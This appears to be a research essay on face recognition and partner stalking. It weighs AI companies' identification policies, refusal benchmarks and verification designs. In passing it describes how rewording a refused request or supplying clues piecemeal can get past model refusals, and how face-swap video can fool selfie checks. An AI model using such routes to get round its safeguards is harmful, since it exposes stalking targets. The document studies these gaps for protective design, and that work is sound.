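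In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) studied five online forums, three of them about infidelity, where people weren't trying to get a request past a provider. Between 18% and 78% of the sampled threads, depending on the forum, dealt with spying on a partner. Some users wanted the name and address of the person they suspected their partner was seeing, which is the kind of question an open search can answer.

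Keywords were bad at picking out these threads. The method had an AUC of 0.62, which means that, given one thread about spying and one about something else, it would rank the spying thread higher 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These users were writing to a sympathetic audience and had little reason to disguise what they wanted. A provider would need to be more accurate than this while working from a single sentence by someone who may be lying.

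AI models that judge intent from wording have a related weakness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. Anyone refused can therefore try again in a more professional tone.

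*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this more systematically, using 115 sets of prompts. Each set had a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. Across 20 models, only 53% of the ambiguous prompts got a safe answer in all five wordings. 21% got an unsafe answer in all five, and for 25% the safety of the answer changed with the wording, although the meaning stayed the same. Privacy was one of the two areas in which models were least consistently safe across the benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. The malicious prompts in this test reveal their purpose, but a stalker's request doesn't have to.

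Some requests do reveal their purpose. If a man writes that his ex-wife will be sorry when he finds her, the provider should believe him, because pretending to be dangerous would not help him get her address. A stated purpose is therefore good evidence of intent when it is harmful, but not when it is protective.

### What else the provider can see

The second premise holds for an anonymous web form that accepts one photo, but many providers know more. They may have an account, a payment record and a search history, and an AI assistant may have an hour of conversation in which the user raged about his ex-wife's new boyfriend. A customer who searches for the same woman's face every week looks more like a stalker than someone checking a date. But a woman looking for new copies of her stolen intimate pictures would also search for her own face every week, and the provider would need to know that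 the face was hers to tell her from a stalker.

People who work with victims don't expect to recognise an abuser from a single act. NNEDV's *Power and Control in Relationships* (2020), a guide from a US network of domestic violence organisations, advises advocates to look at context, intent and effect to tell whether someone is using a pattern of behaviour to control a partner. An advocate can meet a person several times, ask what happened next and notice when the story changes. A chat history can contain some of this information, but only one person's account of it.

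Looking further into that history also has a drawback. A woman may tell an assistant things about her marriage that she has told nobody else. If the provider stores and analyses them to vet her, it creates a file that her husband would want to see.

### False reasons and sincere ones

The third premise holds when a provider asks for the purpose in a text box, because anyone can type "to stay safe". The provider can make lying harder by asking for a signed statement or a court document. This would deter some people, but research on partner abuse shows that some abusers go to considerable trouble to appear to be the victim.

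Reeves, Fitz-Gibbon and colleagues (2023), in *Incredible Women*, analysed the accounts of 54 Australian women who had experienced coercive control and whom the police or courts had treated as perpetrators. Earlier research that they review describes how some abusers bring this about by making sure they call the police first, injuring themselves, or presenting the marks a woman left while defending herself as evidence of an attack. The 54 accounts came from a survey of 1,024 women who had been victims. The survey didn't ask about this kind of abuse, so 54 out of 1,024 can't be used as the rate at which it happens.

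*Misidentification is a significant issue that has enormous consequences*, by the Australian state of Victoria's Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor, describes a couple it calls Caroline and Felix. Caroline decided to leave Felix after he tried to strangle her. Before she could, he took the children, went to the police station and applied for an order against her. He also told child protection workers that she was having a psychotic episode. The report includes a Victoria Police estimate that about 12% of the women police record as the aggressor in partner violence are misidentified. These errors occurred even though officers could generally see both people and the room they were in.

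A convincing manner doesn't reveal much about the purpose either. AIJA's *Victims as (alleged) perpetrators*, part of a handbook for Australian judges, warns that victims may seem agitated or uncooperative while perpetrators seem calmer and more convincing. A support agent or an AI model might likewise respond more favorably to a calm, well-written request than to a frightened and confused one.

Psychologists call it DARVO (deny, attack, reverse victim and offender) when a person accused of wrongdoing claims to be the one wronged. *Associations between defensive victim-blaming responses (DARVO), rape myth acceptance, and sexual harassment* cites a study of 138 students who had confronted someone over a wrong. Nearly 72% reported hearing all three elements in reply. The wrongs could be of any kind, so the figure suggests the response is common in ordinary quarrels but is weak evidence of how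 many stalkers use it.

Misidentification may also be rarer in some places. N8 PRP's *Who is the Victim?*, a study of one English police force, used 2,320 recorded offences of coercive control, 58 case files and interviews with officers and ten victims. The problem did not emerge there in the way it had elsewhere. But because the study started from recorded offences and interviewed so few victims, it could have missed women whom the police never recognised as victims.

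Many people who spy on a partner aren't lying about their reasons. *So-called privacy breeds evil* examines 556 stories from infidelity forums about monitoring a partner. Some posters boasted and others asked what to do next, and their stories show how they came to believe their behaviour was justified. A man may honestly think he has to know where his wife sleeps to protect the children from her. Even a perfect lie detector would clear him, but his search is protective only if the danger is real.

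Purposes can also change after the request. In about a third of the threads on partner surveillance that Tseng and others examined, the spying discussed became more serious as the thread went on. Someone who asks for an address in order to avoid the street might go there drunk months later.

### Deciding without knowing

A provider that can't tell which requests are harmful can still estimate how many are. Let p be the share of harmful requests, B the average benefit of answering a protective one and H the average harm of answering a harmful one. Answering everybody does more good than harm if

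(1 − p)B > pH

Suppose 2% of requests are harmful (p = 0.02), answering a harmless request does 1 unit of good (B = 1), and answering a harmful one does 100 units of harm (H = 100). The expected benefit per request is 0.98 and the expected harm is 2, so the provider should refuse, even though 98 of every 100 people asking mean no harm. At these values of B and H, answering everybody is worthwhile only if fewer than one request in 101 is harmful.

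If the provider adds a check that passes 90% of protective requests and 10% of harmful ones, then out of 1,000 requests, 882 of the 980 protective ones and two of the 20 harmful ones pass. The benefit is now 0.88 per request and the harm 0.20, so the provider should answer the requests that pass. It will wrongly turn away 98 people, which is a real loss but much smaller than turning away all 980. The check also raises the share of harmful requests the provider can tolerate from about 1% to about 8%.

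The important property of a check is the ratio of the protective users' pass rate to the harmful users' pass rate, which is nine here. In this example, any ratio above about two would be enough, and a stated reason might achieve that at first. If 60% of protective users mention their safety without prompting and only 20% of harmful users do, the ratio is three. But the stated purpose can't serve as a test, because once people learn that mentioning safety works, everybody will do it and the ratio will fall to one.

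Better checks can also become less effective as harmful users learn to pass them. If these users pass more than 45% of the time, the expected harm rises to 0.90, slightly more than the benefit, and the provider should go back to refusing.

Nobody has good values for p, B or H. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) quotes a US government survey in which 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men had been stalked by an intimate partner. This shows that the problem is common but doesn't give p, because each case involves one person who might search to stalk and another who might search to stay safe.

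The values also differ by type of request. Finding out whether a dating profile uses a model's portrait exposes an honest man to little harm. If H were 20 for that request, the harm would be 0.40 and the provider could answer everybody without a check. Searching for a current home address exposes a person to much more harm, so a provider that sets one rule for all searches will be too strict with some and too lax with others.

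### When another service would answer

Companies often defend a risky product by saying that people could get the same thing elsewhere. Suppose that a share s of the protective users whom a provider refuses find the answer somewhere else, and a share r of the harmful users do. The provider should then answer if

(1 − p)(1 − s)B > p(1 − r)H

If r and s are equal, the decision is the same as before, because refusing prevents less harm and blocks less benefit in the same proportion. The company's defence therefore works only if harmful users are better than protective ones at finding a substitute. With the earlier numbers, if 80% of harmful users and 30% of protective users would succeed elsewhere, the benefit of answering is 0.69 and the harm is 0.40, so the provider should answer. If the shares are reversed, the benefit is 0.20 and the harm is 1.40, which makes the case for refusing stronger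 than before.

The evidence is mixed on whether one company's refusal would stop someone who means harm. The forum users whom Tseng and colleagues studied could turn to reverse lookup services and private investigators, and they had a community to recommend them. A jealous husband with money and time can probably get round the refusal. But *A Stalker's Paradise*, a study by Freed, Palmer and colleagues with 89 participants, found that many of the methods partners use are technically unsophisticated. People who rely on easy methods may give up when those methods become harder.

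Protective users can also have few alternatives. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) points out that many survivors can't get support from organisations because their abusers control them or they fear stigma. It proposes that AI models could offer some help before a survivor reaches a specialist clinic. A woman whose husband checks her phone may have ten minutes alone with it, and a bare refusal could use up her only chance to ask. But she may need advice on leaving more than she needs anyone's address, so a provider can often refuse the search and still help her.

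If every company justifies offering a harmful service by saying that people could get it from another company, none will stop first and the service will remain available everywhere. A large provider should be especially doubtful of this argument, since its competitors may be pointing to that provider as the alternative.

### Who pays for a mistake

The decision rule weighs benefits against harms, but they fall on different people. If a provider wrongly refuses the woman who wants to avoid her ex-husband, she knows about it and can complain, try again or go to the police or a lawyer. If it wrongly answers a man who is hunting for his wife, the harm falls on her. She had no part in the exchange, so she had no chance to object, and she can't undo the answer. She may never find out how he got her address. That is a good reason to demand a stricter check than the rule alone would require.

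A check based on official documents can also repeat the mistakes in them. Felix applied for an order before Caroline did, so a provider that accepted applications as proof would at first have trusted him and doubted her. Courts correct some of these errors. In Victoria, applications against women are struck out or withdrawn more than twice as often as those against men (29.4% compared with 13.3%), though the Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor notes that this can happen for many reasons. An order made after a judge has heard both sides is therefore much better evidence than an application, but it comes later, and the weeks before the hearing may be the most dangerous.

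The women police are most likely to misidentify in Victoria include Aboriginal women, migrants and women with disabilities. These women would also be the most likely to fail a check that relied on police records, and would lose a source of help because of an earlier police mistake.

### What self-defence would justify

The ethics of self-defence can help judge a search without first deciding whether the searcher is sincere. On the usual view, a person may use force against an attacker only if nothing milder would work, the force is in proportion to the threat, and the attack is imminent. In most American states, the defender's belief in the danger must be reasonable as well as honest. That requirement would rule out many of the people in the forum stories, however strongly they felt.

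Necessity is the most useful of these conditions. A woman who wants to avoid her ex-husband's part of town only needs to know which district he lives in. If she has obtained a restraining order, someone has to find him and serve it, but a police officer or process server can do that without telling her where he lives. Victims must sometimes need the exact address themselves, but such cases seem rare.

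Proportion is easier to satisfy, because looking somebody up is much milder than hitting them. A modest risk can justify checking that a date has given his real name. The same risk less easily justifies a page of results showing his employer, his children and photographs from a party ten years ago. Proportion therefore depends on what the search reveals as well as on how frightened the searcher is.

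Imminence doesn't transfer as well. It makes sense for violence, which a person should use only when nobody else can help in time. But the searches that could protect a victim happen days or weeks before an attack, because she won't stop to upload a photo once it has begun. Some philosophers and lawyers regard imminence mainly as evidence that force is necessary. On that view, an early search can be justified by a specific threat, such as a message promising to come to her office, but not by general unease about a neighbour.

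Self-defence also permits harm only to the person who poses the threat, so it can't justify scanning a supermarket's other customers.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits its setting. A full description of that movement states whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. For example, a patient can properly give their address to a clinic. If the receptionist passes it to the patient's violent ex-husband, the information is the same but the receiver and the terms are wrong.

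A search service that connects public information about a person creates a flow of information that didn't exist before. The service has to justify that flow, and it isn't enough to say, as defenders of open search often do, that the material was already public. A woman's portrait may be on her employer's website and her address in a property register. By joining the two, the service gives her address to a man who has only seen her face on a train, which neither the employer nor the registry did.

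The searcher's purpose isn't one of the five items, although the terms may limit use. The theory therefore focuses on facts that someone could in principle check, but an anonymous service lacks the most important one, the receiver's identity.

Existing norms can also be unclear or bad. For a long time, the idea that a marriage is a private matter protected violent husbands. No settled norm exists yet for looking up a date's face. In such cases, Nissenbaum compares the old and new practices by their effects on people's interests and on the purposes of the setting. Dating involves strangers deciding whether to trust each other, which supports checking that a man's name is real much more than it supports finding his home address before the first date.

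### Features that carry information

Several features of a system or a request are easier to observe than a purpose, and harder to fake.

| Feature | More typical of protection | More typical of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on the list | People who have threatened or attacked someone | People chosen for their identity, employer or opinions |
| Who approaches whom | The target comes to the operator | The operator goes looking for the target |
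| What comes back | An alert, or a yes or no | A name, an address or a daily routine |
| Secrecy | The target can find out and object | The target has no way to know |
| Scale | A few faces at one place | A whole crowd, or one person everywhere |
| Retention | Short, with a fixed end | A record that keeps growing |

A provider can build many of these distinctions into the product, so it doesn't have to rely on what users say about their purpose. If an alarm recognises one man at one front door and sends only an alert, its owner can't use it to discover where he lives, whatever her purpose. A request for a former partner's address is on the harmful side in two respects, because the asker goes looking for the target and receives a location. A provider can refuse that request without accusing the asker of lying.

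No single feature of a request is decisive. A short list of targets doesn't rule out stalking, because a stalker usually has only one target. Secrecy doesn't prove bad intent, because a woman in hiding has an excellent reason to keep her precautions secret from the man she fears. A camera that waits for people to approach, as a doorbell does, can still be used for stalking if it is in a window opposite the victim's flat. The lawyers whom Madison Square Garden turned away had also approached the operator, and it was the choice of people on the list that showed the system wasn't protective.

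Features can be combined, however. If two independent features are each three times as common in protective uses as in harmful ones, their combined ratio is nine, the same as for the check in the earlier example. In practice features often overlap. An operator who hides a system is also likely to keep its records for a long time, so those two features together provide less information than the product of their ratios suggests.

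An AI model answering a single message usually can't see any list, but it controls what it returns. Yuan and colleagues took a similar approach to ambiguous requests in general, training GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies an answer's helpfulness by its safety, so that a dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is. This training puts less weight on guessing the user's intent and more on what the answer would enable. GPT-5 answered ambiguous requests safely nine percentage points more often than o3 did. The models differed in other ways, but safety on such requests also improved in an experiment that changed only the safety training.

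Most of those ambiguous requests concerned illegal activity in general. Identification is harder to handle with a partial answer, because an explanation of fireworks can leave out the quantities and still be informative, but a home address is either right or wrong. Even the name of the town may be enough for a man to find his ex-wife if he knows where her sister lives.

Uppaal and colleagues found that vagueness is generally a poor safeguard. When models stayed on the risky topic but answered in general terms, 58% of the answers were unsafe, a slightly higher share than when they answered directly. The share fell to 19% when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it. If a user asks for a former partner's address "to stay safe", the model might instead explain how to keep the user's own address out of public records, or how to ask a court to bar the former partner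 from the user's street. That would help a woman who is hiding from her ex-husband without helping a man find his wife.

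## What AI companies forbid and what their models do

Companies that make general AI models can't tell a user's purpose any better than PimEyes can, so their rules on identification mostly don't rely on it. A company can ban a capability, such as recognising faces in a crowd, regardless of who uses it or why. It can also ban a purpose, such as finding someone in order to harass them, or require the consent of the person identified.

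A capability ban is the easiest to apply because the company only has to notice what the user is doing, but it stops victims as well as stalkers. A purpose ban separates the two in principle, but in practice it depends heavily on what users admit. A consent rule protects everyone who could be identified, including stalkers.

### Anthropic

The current policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says they draw partly on surveillance misuse the company saw over the past year.

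Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has two clauses on finding and following people, and only the second depends on the user's reasons. The first forbids users to target or track a person without consent by monitoring things such as their location, biometrics or online activities, and it gives face recognition as an example. The second forbids identifying, unmasking or locating people from anonymous activity, or compiling a file on someone, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm".

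A woman who wants to find out who is sending her anonymous threats, so that she can report him, therefore seems to be within the rules. She isn't if she wants software to recognise her former husband at the door. Risk doesn't easily explain this difference, because unmasking an anonymous account can be as dangerous as recognising a face. Anthropic may have wanted to leave room for people who unmask others as part of their work, and it does exempt journalism that has no forbidden purpose. The word "surveil" also makes the unmasking clause stricter than it first looks, because a victim who monitors her stalker's accounts is arguably surveilling him.

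It isn't clear whether a single face search counts as tracking. The word "monitoring" suggests ongoing activity, but the clause also covers analyzing data collected earlier. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic forbids collecting biometric data without permission. A cautious user would conclude that searching for a stranger's face isn't allowed.

Anthropic's rules are clearer for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by operating a browser. In the July 2026 version of *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, the company tells users not to have agents use "facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites", and it makes no exception for consent. Taken literally, the rules allow a woman to search PimEyes for stolen pictures of herself but not to have Claude run the search for her. Anthropic may not have intended this, because the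 guidance is supposed to illustrate a policy that permits tracking people with their consent.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list "facial recognition databases without data subject consent" and "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" among the things customers may never do. The previous version contained both clauses in the same words. The November revision dealt with other matters, such as using OpenAI's models to train competing ones.

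OpenAI's wording resembles the EU's AI Act but covers more. The Act bans live remote identification in public only for law enforcement, with some exceptions, while OpenAI's clause applies to everybody. The Act also bans building face databases through untargeted scraping. OpenAI's database clause would cover even a shop that keeps face templates of 12 shoplifters from its own cameras. It would probably also rule out Tesco's searches of stored footage, which aren't live, because the thieves haven't consented.

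The Act counts shops and ticketed venues as publicly accessible. OpenAI doesn't define "public spaces" in its policy, so it's unclear whether the policy covers a doorbell camera that overlooks the pavement.

Despite the word "never", OpenAI may exempt specific partners from certain restrictions after considering who they are, what they plan to do and which safeguards they have. The company doesn't specify whether the face clauses are among those restrictions, and its example of an approved use is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A supermarket chain could ask for an exemption, but a woman protected by a restraining order would hardly count as a partner.

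Usage policies bind customers, whereas OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. What counts as private depends partly on context. In one example, the model gives the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but refuses to give her personal mobile number. Neither developers nor users can override this rule, and OpenAI explicitly rejects a "good cause" exception. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce a version dated 18 August 2026 and list no change to the privacy rule.

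Under the *Model Spec*, the model should also assume the best and help if a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the answer. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. But if the user reveals an illicit purpose, it should refuse even information that it would otherwise have given. A stated purpose can therefore count against a user but never in their favour. For example, describing a restraining order gets a woman no closer to an address than a man who gives no reason for asking.

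Users can have the model work on private information they supply. In OpenAI's example, someone uploads an alumni directory and receives a spreadsheet of names, years and phone numbers. The company reasons that rearranging the information adds little risk because the user already has it. This reasoning holds for a directory but is weaker for 300 photographs of one woman, because sorting them by place and time of day could reveal a routine that no single photograph shows.

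### Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Microsoft controls the use of its face recognition mainly by screening customers. Since 2022, businesses have had to apply for access to the identification and verification functions of its Azure Face service and describe their intended use. Amazon's Rekognition is open to ordinary customers of its cloud service, who can build a collection of faces and search it. A competent programmer could use it to set up a ban list within days. Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition for face recognition in 2020 but let shops continue, and it leaves shops responsible for following privacy law.

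Google's December 2024 generative AI policy forbade tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using biometrics without consent where the law requires consent. The biometrics clause therefore restricted users more in Illinois, which has a biometric law, than in states without one.

Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, barred users from inferring private information about people, including their identity, without a legal right to do so. Anyone can download those models, so Meta generally can't see whether users comply. The January 2025 policy of xAI, which makes Grok, included a general ban on violating a person's privacy.

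### A ban list, a stalker alert and a scam check

The table applies five of these clauses to a shop that wants to recognise banned customers, a woman who wants an alert when her stalker appears, and a woman who wants to check her date. The clauses on tracking, unmasking and agents are Anthropic's, and those on databases and live identification are OpenAI's.

| Clause | What it restricts | Ban list | Stalker alert | Scam check |
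|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking without consent | Consent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear for a single search |
| No unmasking in order to harass, surveil or harm | Purpose | Rarely relevant | Allows her to unmask anonymous threats | Allowed |
| No face recognition sites for agents | Capability | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbids face search but not reverse image search |
| No face databases without consent | Consent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Doesn't cover comparing two photos |
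| No live identification in public | Capability | Forbidden | Forbidden at a venue, unclear at a front door | Not relevant |

These clauses bind only people who use the two companies' products. Sainsbury's buys its system from Facewatch, so neither policy covers the cameras unless the system uses one of the companies' models. The policies could still apply when people use those models for related work. Anthropic forbids improving tools designed for prohibited surveillance, so an engineer who asked Claude to speed up the matching of shoppers' faces would probably break the rule, but a manager who asked it to make a letter to banned customers clearer wouldn't.

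The clauses apply no matter who is on the list. A shop that lists three men who attacked its cashiers breaks the same rules as an arena that lists its opponents' lawyers, because neither has the consent of the people listed. The companies have some excuse for ignoring the difference, since they usually can't see a customer's list.

Relative to the strength of the case for it, the stalker alert fares worst under these rules. A consent rule lets the man block the alert even when a judge has ordered him to stay away. Anthropic exempts tracking in consumer apps "where a user has opted in", but the exemption covers only people who have agreed to be tracked themselves, so the woman can't opt in on his behalf. In a similar example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user reports that someone is hanging around outside the house late at night and won't leave, and the approved answer starts with calling the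 emergency services. That is the right advice for that night, but the woman also needs a warning when the man comes back, which it doesn't provide.

The woman checking her date can get much of what she needs without a face search. She can ask an AI model whether his messages follow the usual pattern of a romance scam, whether the hospital he mentions exists, and how to run a reverse image search on his photo. But if the photo is his and only the life story is false, she would need a face search, which the rules forbid.

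### Faces, names and captions

Before OpenAI released image input to the public, it trained its models to refuse to identify people from their faces. The system card for GPT-4V, a September 2023 report on the model's risks, describes a test with photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and, as stand-ins for private people, OpenAI employees. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy at naming people fell to zero. The result is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows that a company can train a model to refuse simple requests of this kind almost every time.

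The refusal covered film stars as well as employees, even though naming an actor on a film poster harms nobody. A model that names only famous people has to decide who is famous enough, and a woman with 20,000 followers may be well known to her stalker and to few others. The model will also sometimes mistake a private person for a public figure, which is dangerous if that figure is wanted for murder.

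Much of the burden of these restrictions falls on blind users. In the same document, OpenAI said it hoped to find a way to let them identify people as sighted people do without compromising everyone else's privacy.

Anthropic's approach was similar. In 2024 it published the standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under which the model had to behave as though it couldn't recognise any face. If the user supplied a name, the model could give information about the person with that name but couldn't confirm that the picture showed them. This restriction matters little to a student asking about a politician's career, but the woman with a date wants only that confirmation. If she writes that the photo shows Daniel, a surgeon in Leeds, she can learn that a surgeon called Daniel works there, but not whether he is the man in the photo.

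A model can read a name from a caption or badge without using the face. This makes captions and badges useful but easy to abuse. If a scammer puts a doctor's name under a stolen portrait, a model that relies on the caption will repeat the false name. And a rule against face recognition won't stop a model from naming a nurse whose badge is visible in a stalker's photo.

### How often models refuse to connect the clues

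The MultiPriv benchmark tests whether models can link pictures and documents about invented people, which is a different task from naming a stranger. Sun and colleagues separate a model's refusals from its mistakes by also measuring how often it was right when it answered.

| Model | Refused | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 92% |
| QvQ-72B | 9% | 70% |
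| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 0% | 85% |

OpenAI's two models were at least as able as the others to link the clues but refused far more often. An application that sends a refused question to another model would lose little accuracy and get an answer almost every time. (A separate breakdown puts GPT-5's refusals at about 50%, which fits its accuracy figures better.)

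Claude Sonnet 4 isn't in this comparison, but it scored 0.807 on the same tasks. Since refusals lower that score, it refused at most about a fifth of them. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's rules, because the people were invented and the tasks didn't require the model to name a stranger. The score suggests that a model can decline to recognise faces and still be very good at assembling a file on someone.

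GPT-5's refusals depended on the kind of clue. It completed only 29% of the simplest linking tasks in English, such as judging whether two pictures show the same person, but 89% of those that combine a text with a picture. The 89% is rough, because the scores are consistent with a set of only 27 such questions, but the gap is large and points to the same weakness as captions and badges. The researchers also found that models refused, on average, only 2.6% to 4% of tasks that just involved recognising or extracting private details. A user who gets the details one at a time can connect them without help. Photographs of places can also help users get around refusals, since the models in the VeilLens study often used buildings and signs to work out where a picture was taken.

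Refusals also varied with two factors unrelated to the person in the picture: the amount of computation used for reasoning and the language of the question. GPT-5 refused 30% of the linking tasks with little computation for reasoning, about 50% at the medium setting and 68% at the highest. At the medium setting, it refused 56% of the Chinese questions and 43% of the English ones. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, refused 28% in Chinese and 8% in English.

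Asking GPT-5 to think step by step raised its score from 0.52 to 0.55, and a more detailed instruction to link the evidence raised it to 0.57. The instructions seem to have improved its answers without making it more willing to give them, since its accuracy on the questions it answered rose in almost the same proportion, from 87% to 95%.

These models are no longer the latest. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Newer models may refuse more or less often, but the older downloadable ones will remain usable as long as somebody keeps a copy.

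A published rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against the behaviour documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 20 questions for each rule and other AI models as judges. The companies' flagship models followed their own company's rules 84% of the time for Anthropic, 74% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Some questions were deliberately difficult and few concerned privacy, so these aren't failure rates for everyday use or for requests about faces. Newer versions weren't reliably better than older ones, which is a reason to test each model instead of assuming it still follows the rules an earlier version did.

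### The case for refusing every time

A model that refuses to name any private person from a face doesn't have to assess the user's reasons for asking. If a model does weigh those reasons, a stalker could try ten versions of his story in ten minutes and would need only one to work, since new wording alone can change the answer.

Refusal also keeps an assistant from giving the user a wrong name with no sign that it might be wrong. A face search engine at least returns a page of similar faces, so the user can see that some of them are strangers. After the shooting in Minneapolis, people used a face that Grok had invented to accuse men who were not involved.

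Scale is another argument for it. A free assistant with face search would make the tool available to hundreds of millions of people, including many who have never heard of PimEyes and wouldn't pay for it.

But PimEyes and its competitors are still available. A stalker with a credit card loses only a few minutes if Claude or ChatGPT refuses a face search, while a victim may not know that other services exist. Nobody has measured whether stalkers or victims more often find another service after a refusal, and the rate among stalkers probably differs between a jealous man acting on impulse and one who has been planning for months.

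How a model refuses also matters, because a frightened woman may take a bare refusal as an accusation, even though Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean they have broken the policy. The version of OpenAI's rules that Ahmed and colleagues tested called for refusals of about one sentence, with a short apology. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a style in which the model helps as far as it safely can. The model still doesn't name the person she is asking about, but it may tell her how to apply for a restraining order or which details the police will need.

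Refusing every request to name a stranger from a photo seems right for a general assistant for now. The possible harm is severe, the person in the photo has no say, and the assistant has no good way to check why the user is asking. The argument for refusing is much weaker for other uses that broad rules forbid, such as a blind man recognising friends with their permission or a woman looking for copies of her own pictures.

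## Ways to let protective uses through

PimEyes could make customers prove that the face they upload is their own. An AI company could ask a user for a court order before helping her watch for a stalker. Any such control lets in some people who mean harm and turns away some who need protection. It matters how often cheating works and how much a cheater would gain.

### Searching only for one's own face

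In a live selfie check, the user looks into a camera and follows instructions given in random order, such as to turn their head or cover an eye. Software checks that a real person is responding, then compares the face with the uploaded photo.

A stalker could try to pass as the woman by replacing his face with hers in live video. Free software can do this with a single public photo, and he probably has several. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested a check against two such programs, with six volunteers. The check accepted two of 72 face-swap attempts (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine ones (11.1%).

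The volunteers all came from one broad ethnic group, and the researchers left out sessions that timed out. On these figures a genuine user is still 32 times as likely to pass as an impostor, a far better ratio than the service could get by asking users to state their reason. But if attempts were independent, a stalker would have a 50% chance of getting in within about 25 tries, so the service would have to lock him out well before that. It would also need another check for people who can't turn their heads.

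The instructions need regular testing too. With one of the programs, swaps were harder to detect when people covered part of their face than when they sat still, possibly because the researchers turned on a setting that keeps hands visible in front of the false face. No selfie check detects coercion, so a husband who makes his wife sit in front of the camera will see whatever the search finds.

YouTube already offers creators a search for AI-made videos of themselves. A creator submits a government ID and a selfie video, and the system checks each newly uploaded video once for the faces of enrolled people. It scans everybody in the video, including children, but immediately discards faces that match nobody enrolled. A user can't look up a stranger with it because it searches only for people who have enrolled themselves. In May 2026 the company was opening it to all creators over 18, according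 to Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*.

However, YouTube's system finds only new videos on one site. It would have missed Cher Scarlett's pictures, which were years old and elsewhere on the web. A service needs a large index of faces to find pictures like those, and the selfie check would then be the main thing preventing a stalker from searching that index.

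PimEyes's owner told Biometric Update that no platform can guarantee complete protection from misuse, which is true but a poor reason to have no check. According to CPO Magazine, the company's terms also allow searches for people who have consented, and a consenting friend could take the selfie check herself. The check would still block anyone who needs to find out about a person unwilling to take it.

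### Matching without naming

The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII, a free service for people who fear that someone will share their intimate pictures. The user selects a picture on her device, which computes a hash, a short fingerprint like the one reverse image search uses to find copies. According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms look for matches among the pictures on their own sites. SWGfL explains that a match goes to moderation, so the platform removes the picture only if it breaks the platform's rules.

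An impostor gains almost nothing from using StopNCII. If a man submits the hash of a woman's holiday photo, he doesn't learn her name or where the photo appears, and a moderator will see that it isn't intimate. StopNCII can therefore safely take people at their word, but a face search engine can't.

StopNCII.org leaves some victims without help. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out that a victim needs a copy of the picture, and sometimes only the person threatening her has one. Sites that don't take part also won't look for the picture. By November 2025 people were using the service to protect 2 million images, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many pictures platforms took down.

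A similar service for dating could tell a user that a profile photo also appears under other names, without revealing those names or linking to the pages. She would know enough to be suspicious, and a stalker who uploaded a woman's photo would learn very little. But searching the photo of an honest man whose pictures scammers had stolen would give the same result as searching a scammer's, so the service should present the result as a reason to ask the person about the photo.

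Even yes-or-no answers can give away a name if the user can ask enough questions. Suppose a service confirms whether a face belongs to a name the user types in. A man who knows that a woman is one of 200 people on a hospital's staff page would need about 100 guesses on average to find her name. If he could ask about half the remaining names at once, he would need at most eight questions. The service would have to limit the number of questions about each face as well as the number from each account, because he can open more accounts.

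### Proof of a threat

A court order shows that someone other than the asker has considered the danger. In England and Wales, police can ask a magistrates' court for a stalking protection order, and breaching one is punishable by up to five years in prison. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, explains that courts will also be able to make such an order at the end of a trial without a police application, even if they acquit the defendant. The standard of proof, set out explicitly in the law, is the balance of probability. An order therefore doesn't prove a crime, but it is a judgement about risk, which is the relevant question for a warning system.

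Most victims have no order to show. The factsheet cites a survey estimating that 2.9% of adults, or roughly 1.4 million people, experienced stalking in the year to March 2025. That is about ten times the number of stalking offences police recorded in the year to September, though the comparison is rough because one victim can account for several offences. A provider that insisted on official papers would turn away the great majority of victims, including those who don't know who is following them.

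The provider must also check that the protection order is real, because an image generator can produce a convincing fake in seconds. American police can look up orders in a national database, but private companies generally can't. Federal law limits what courts may publish online about these orders, to avoid revealing who the victims are or where they live. A provider could phone the court, but that would be slow for a service with many users. It should also check that the order followed a full hearing.

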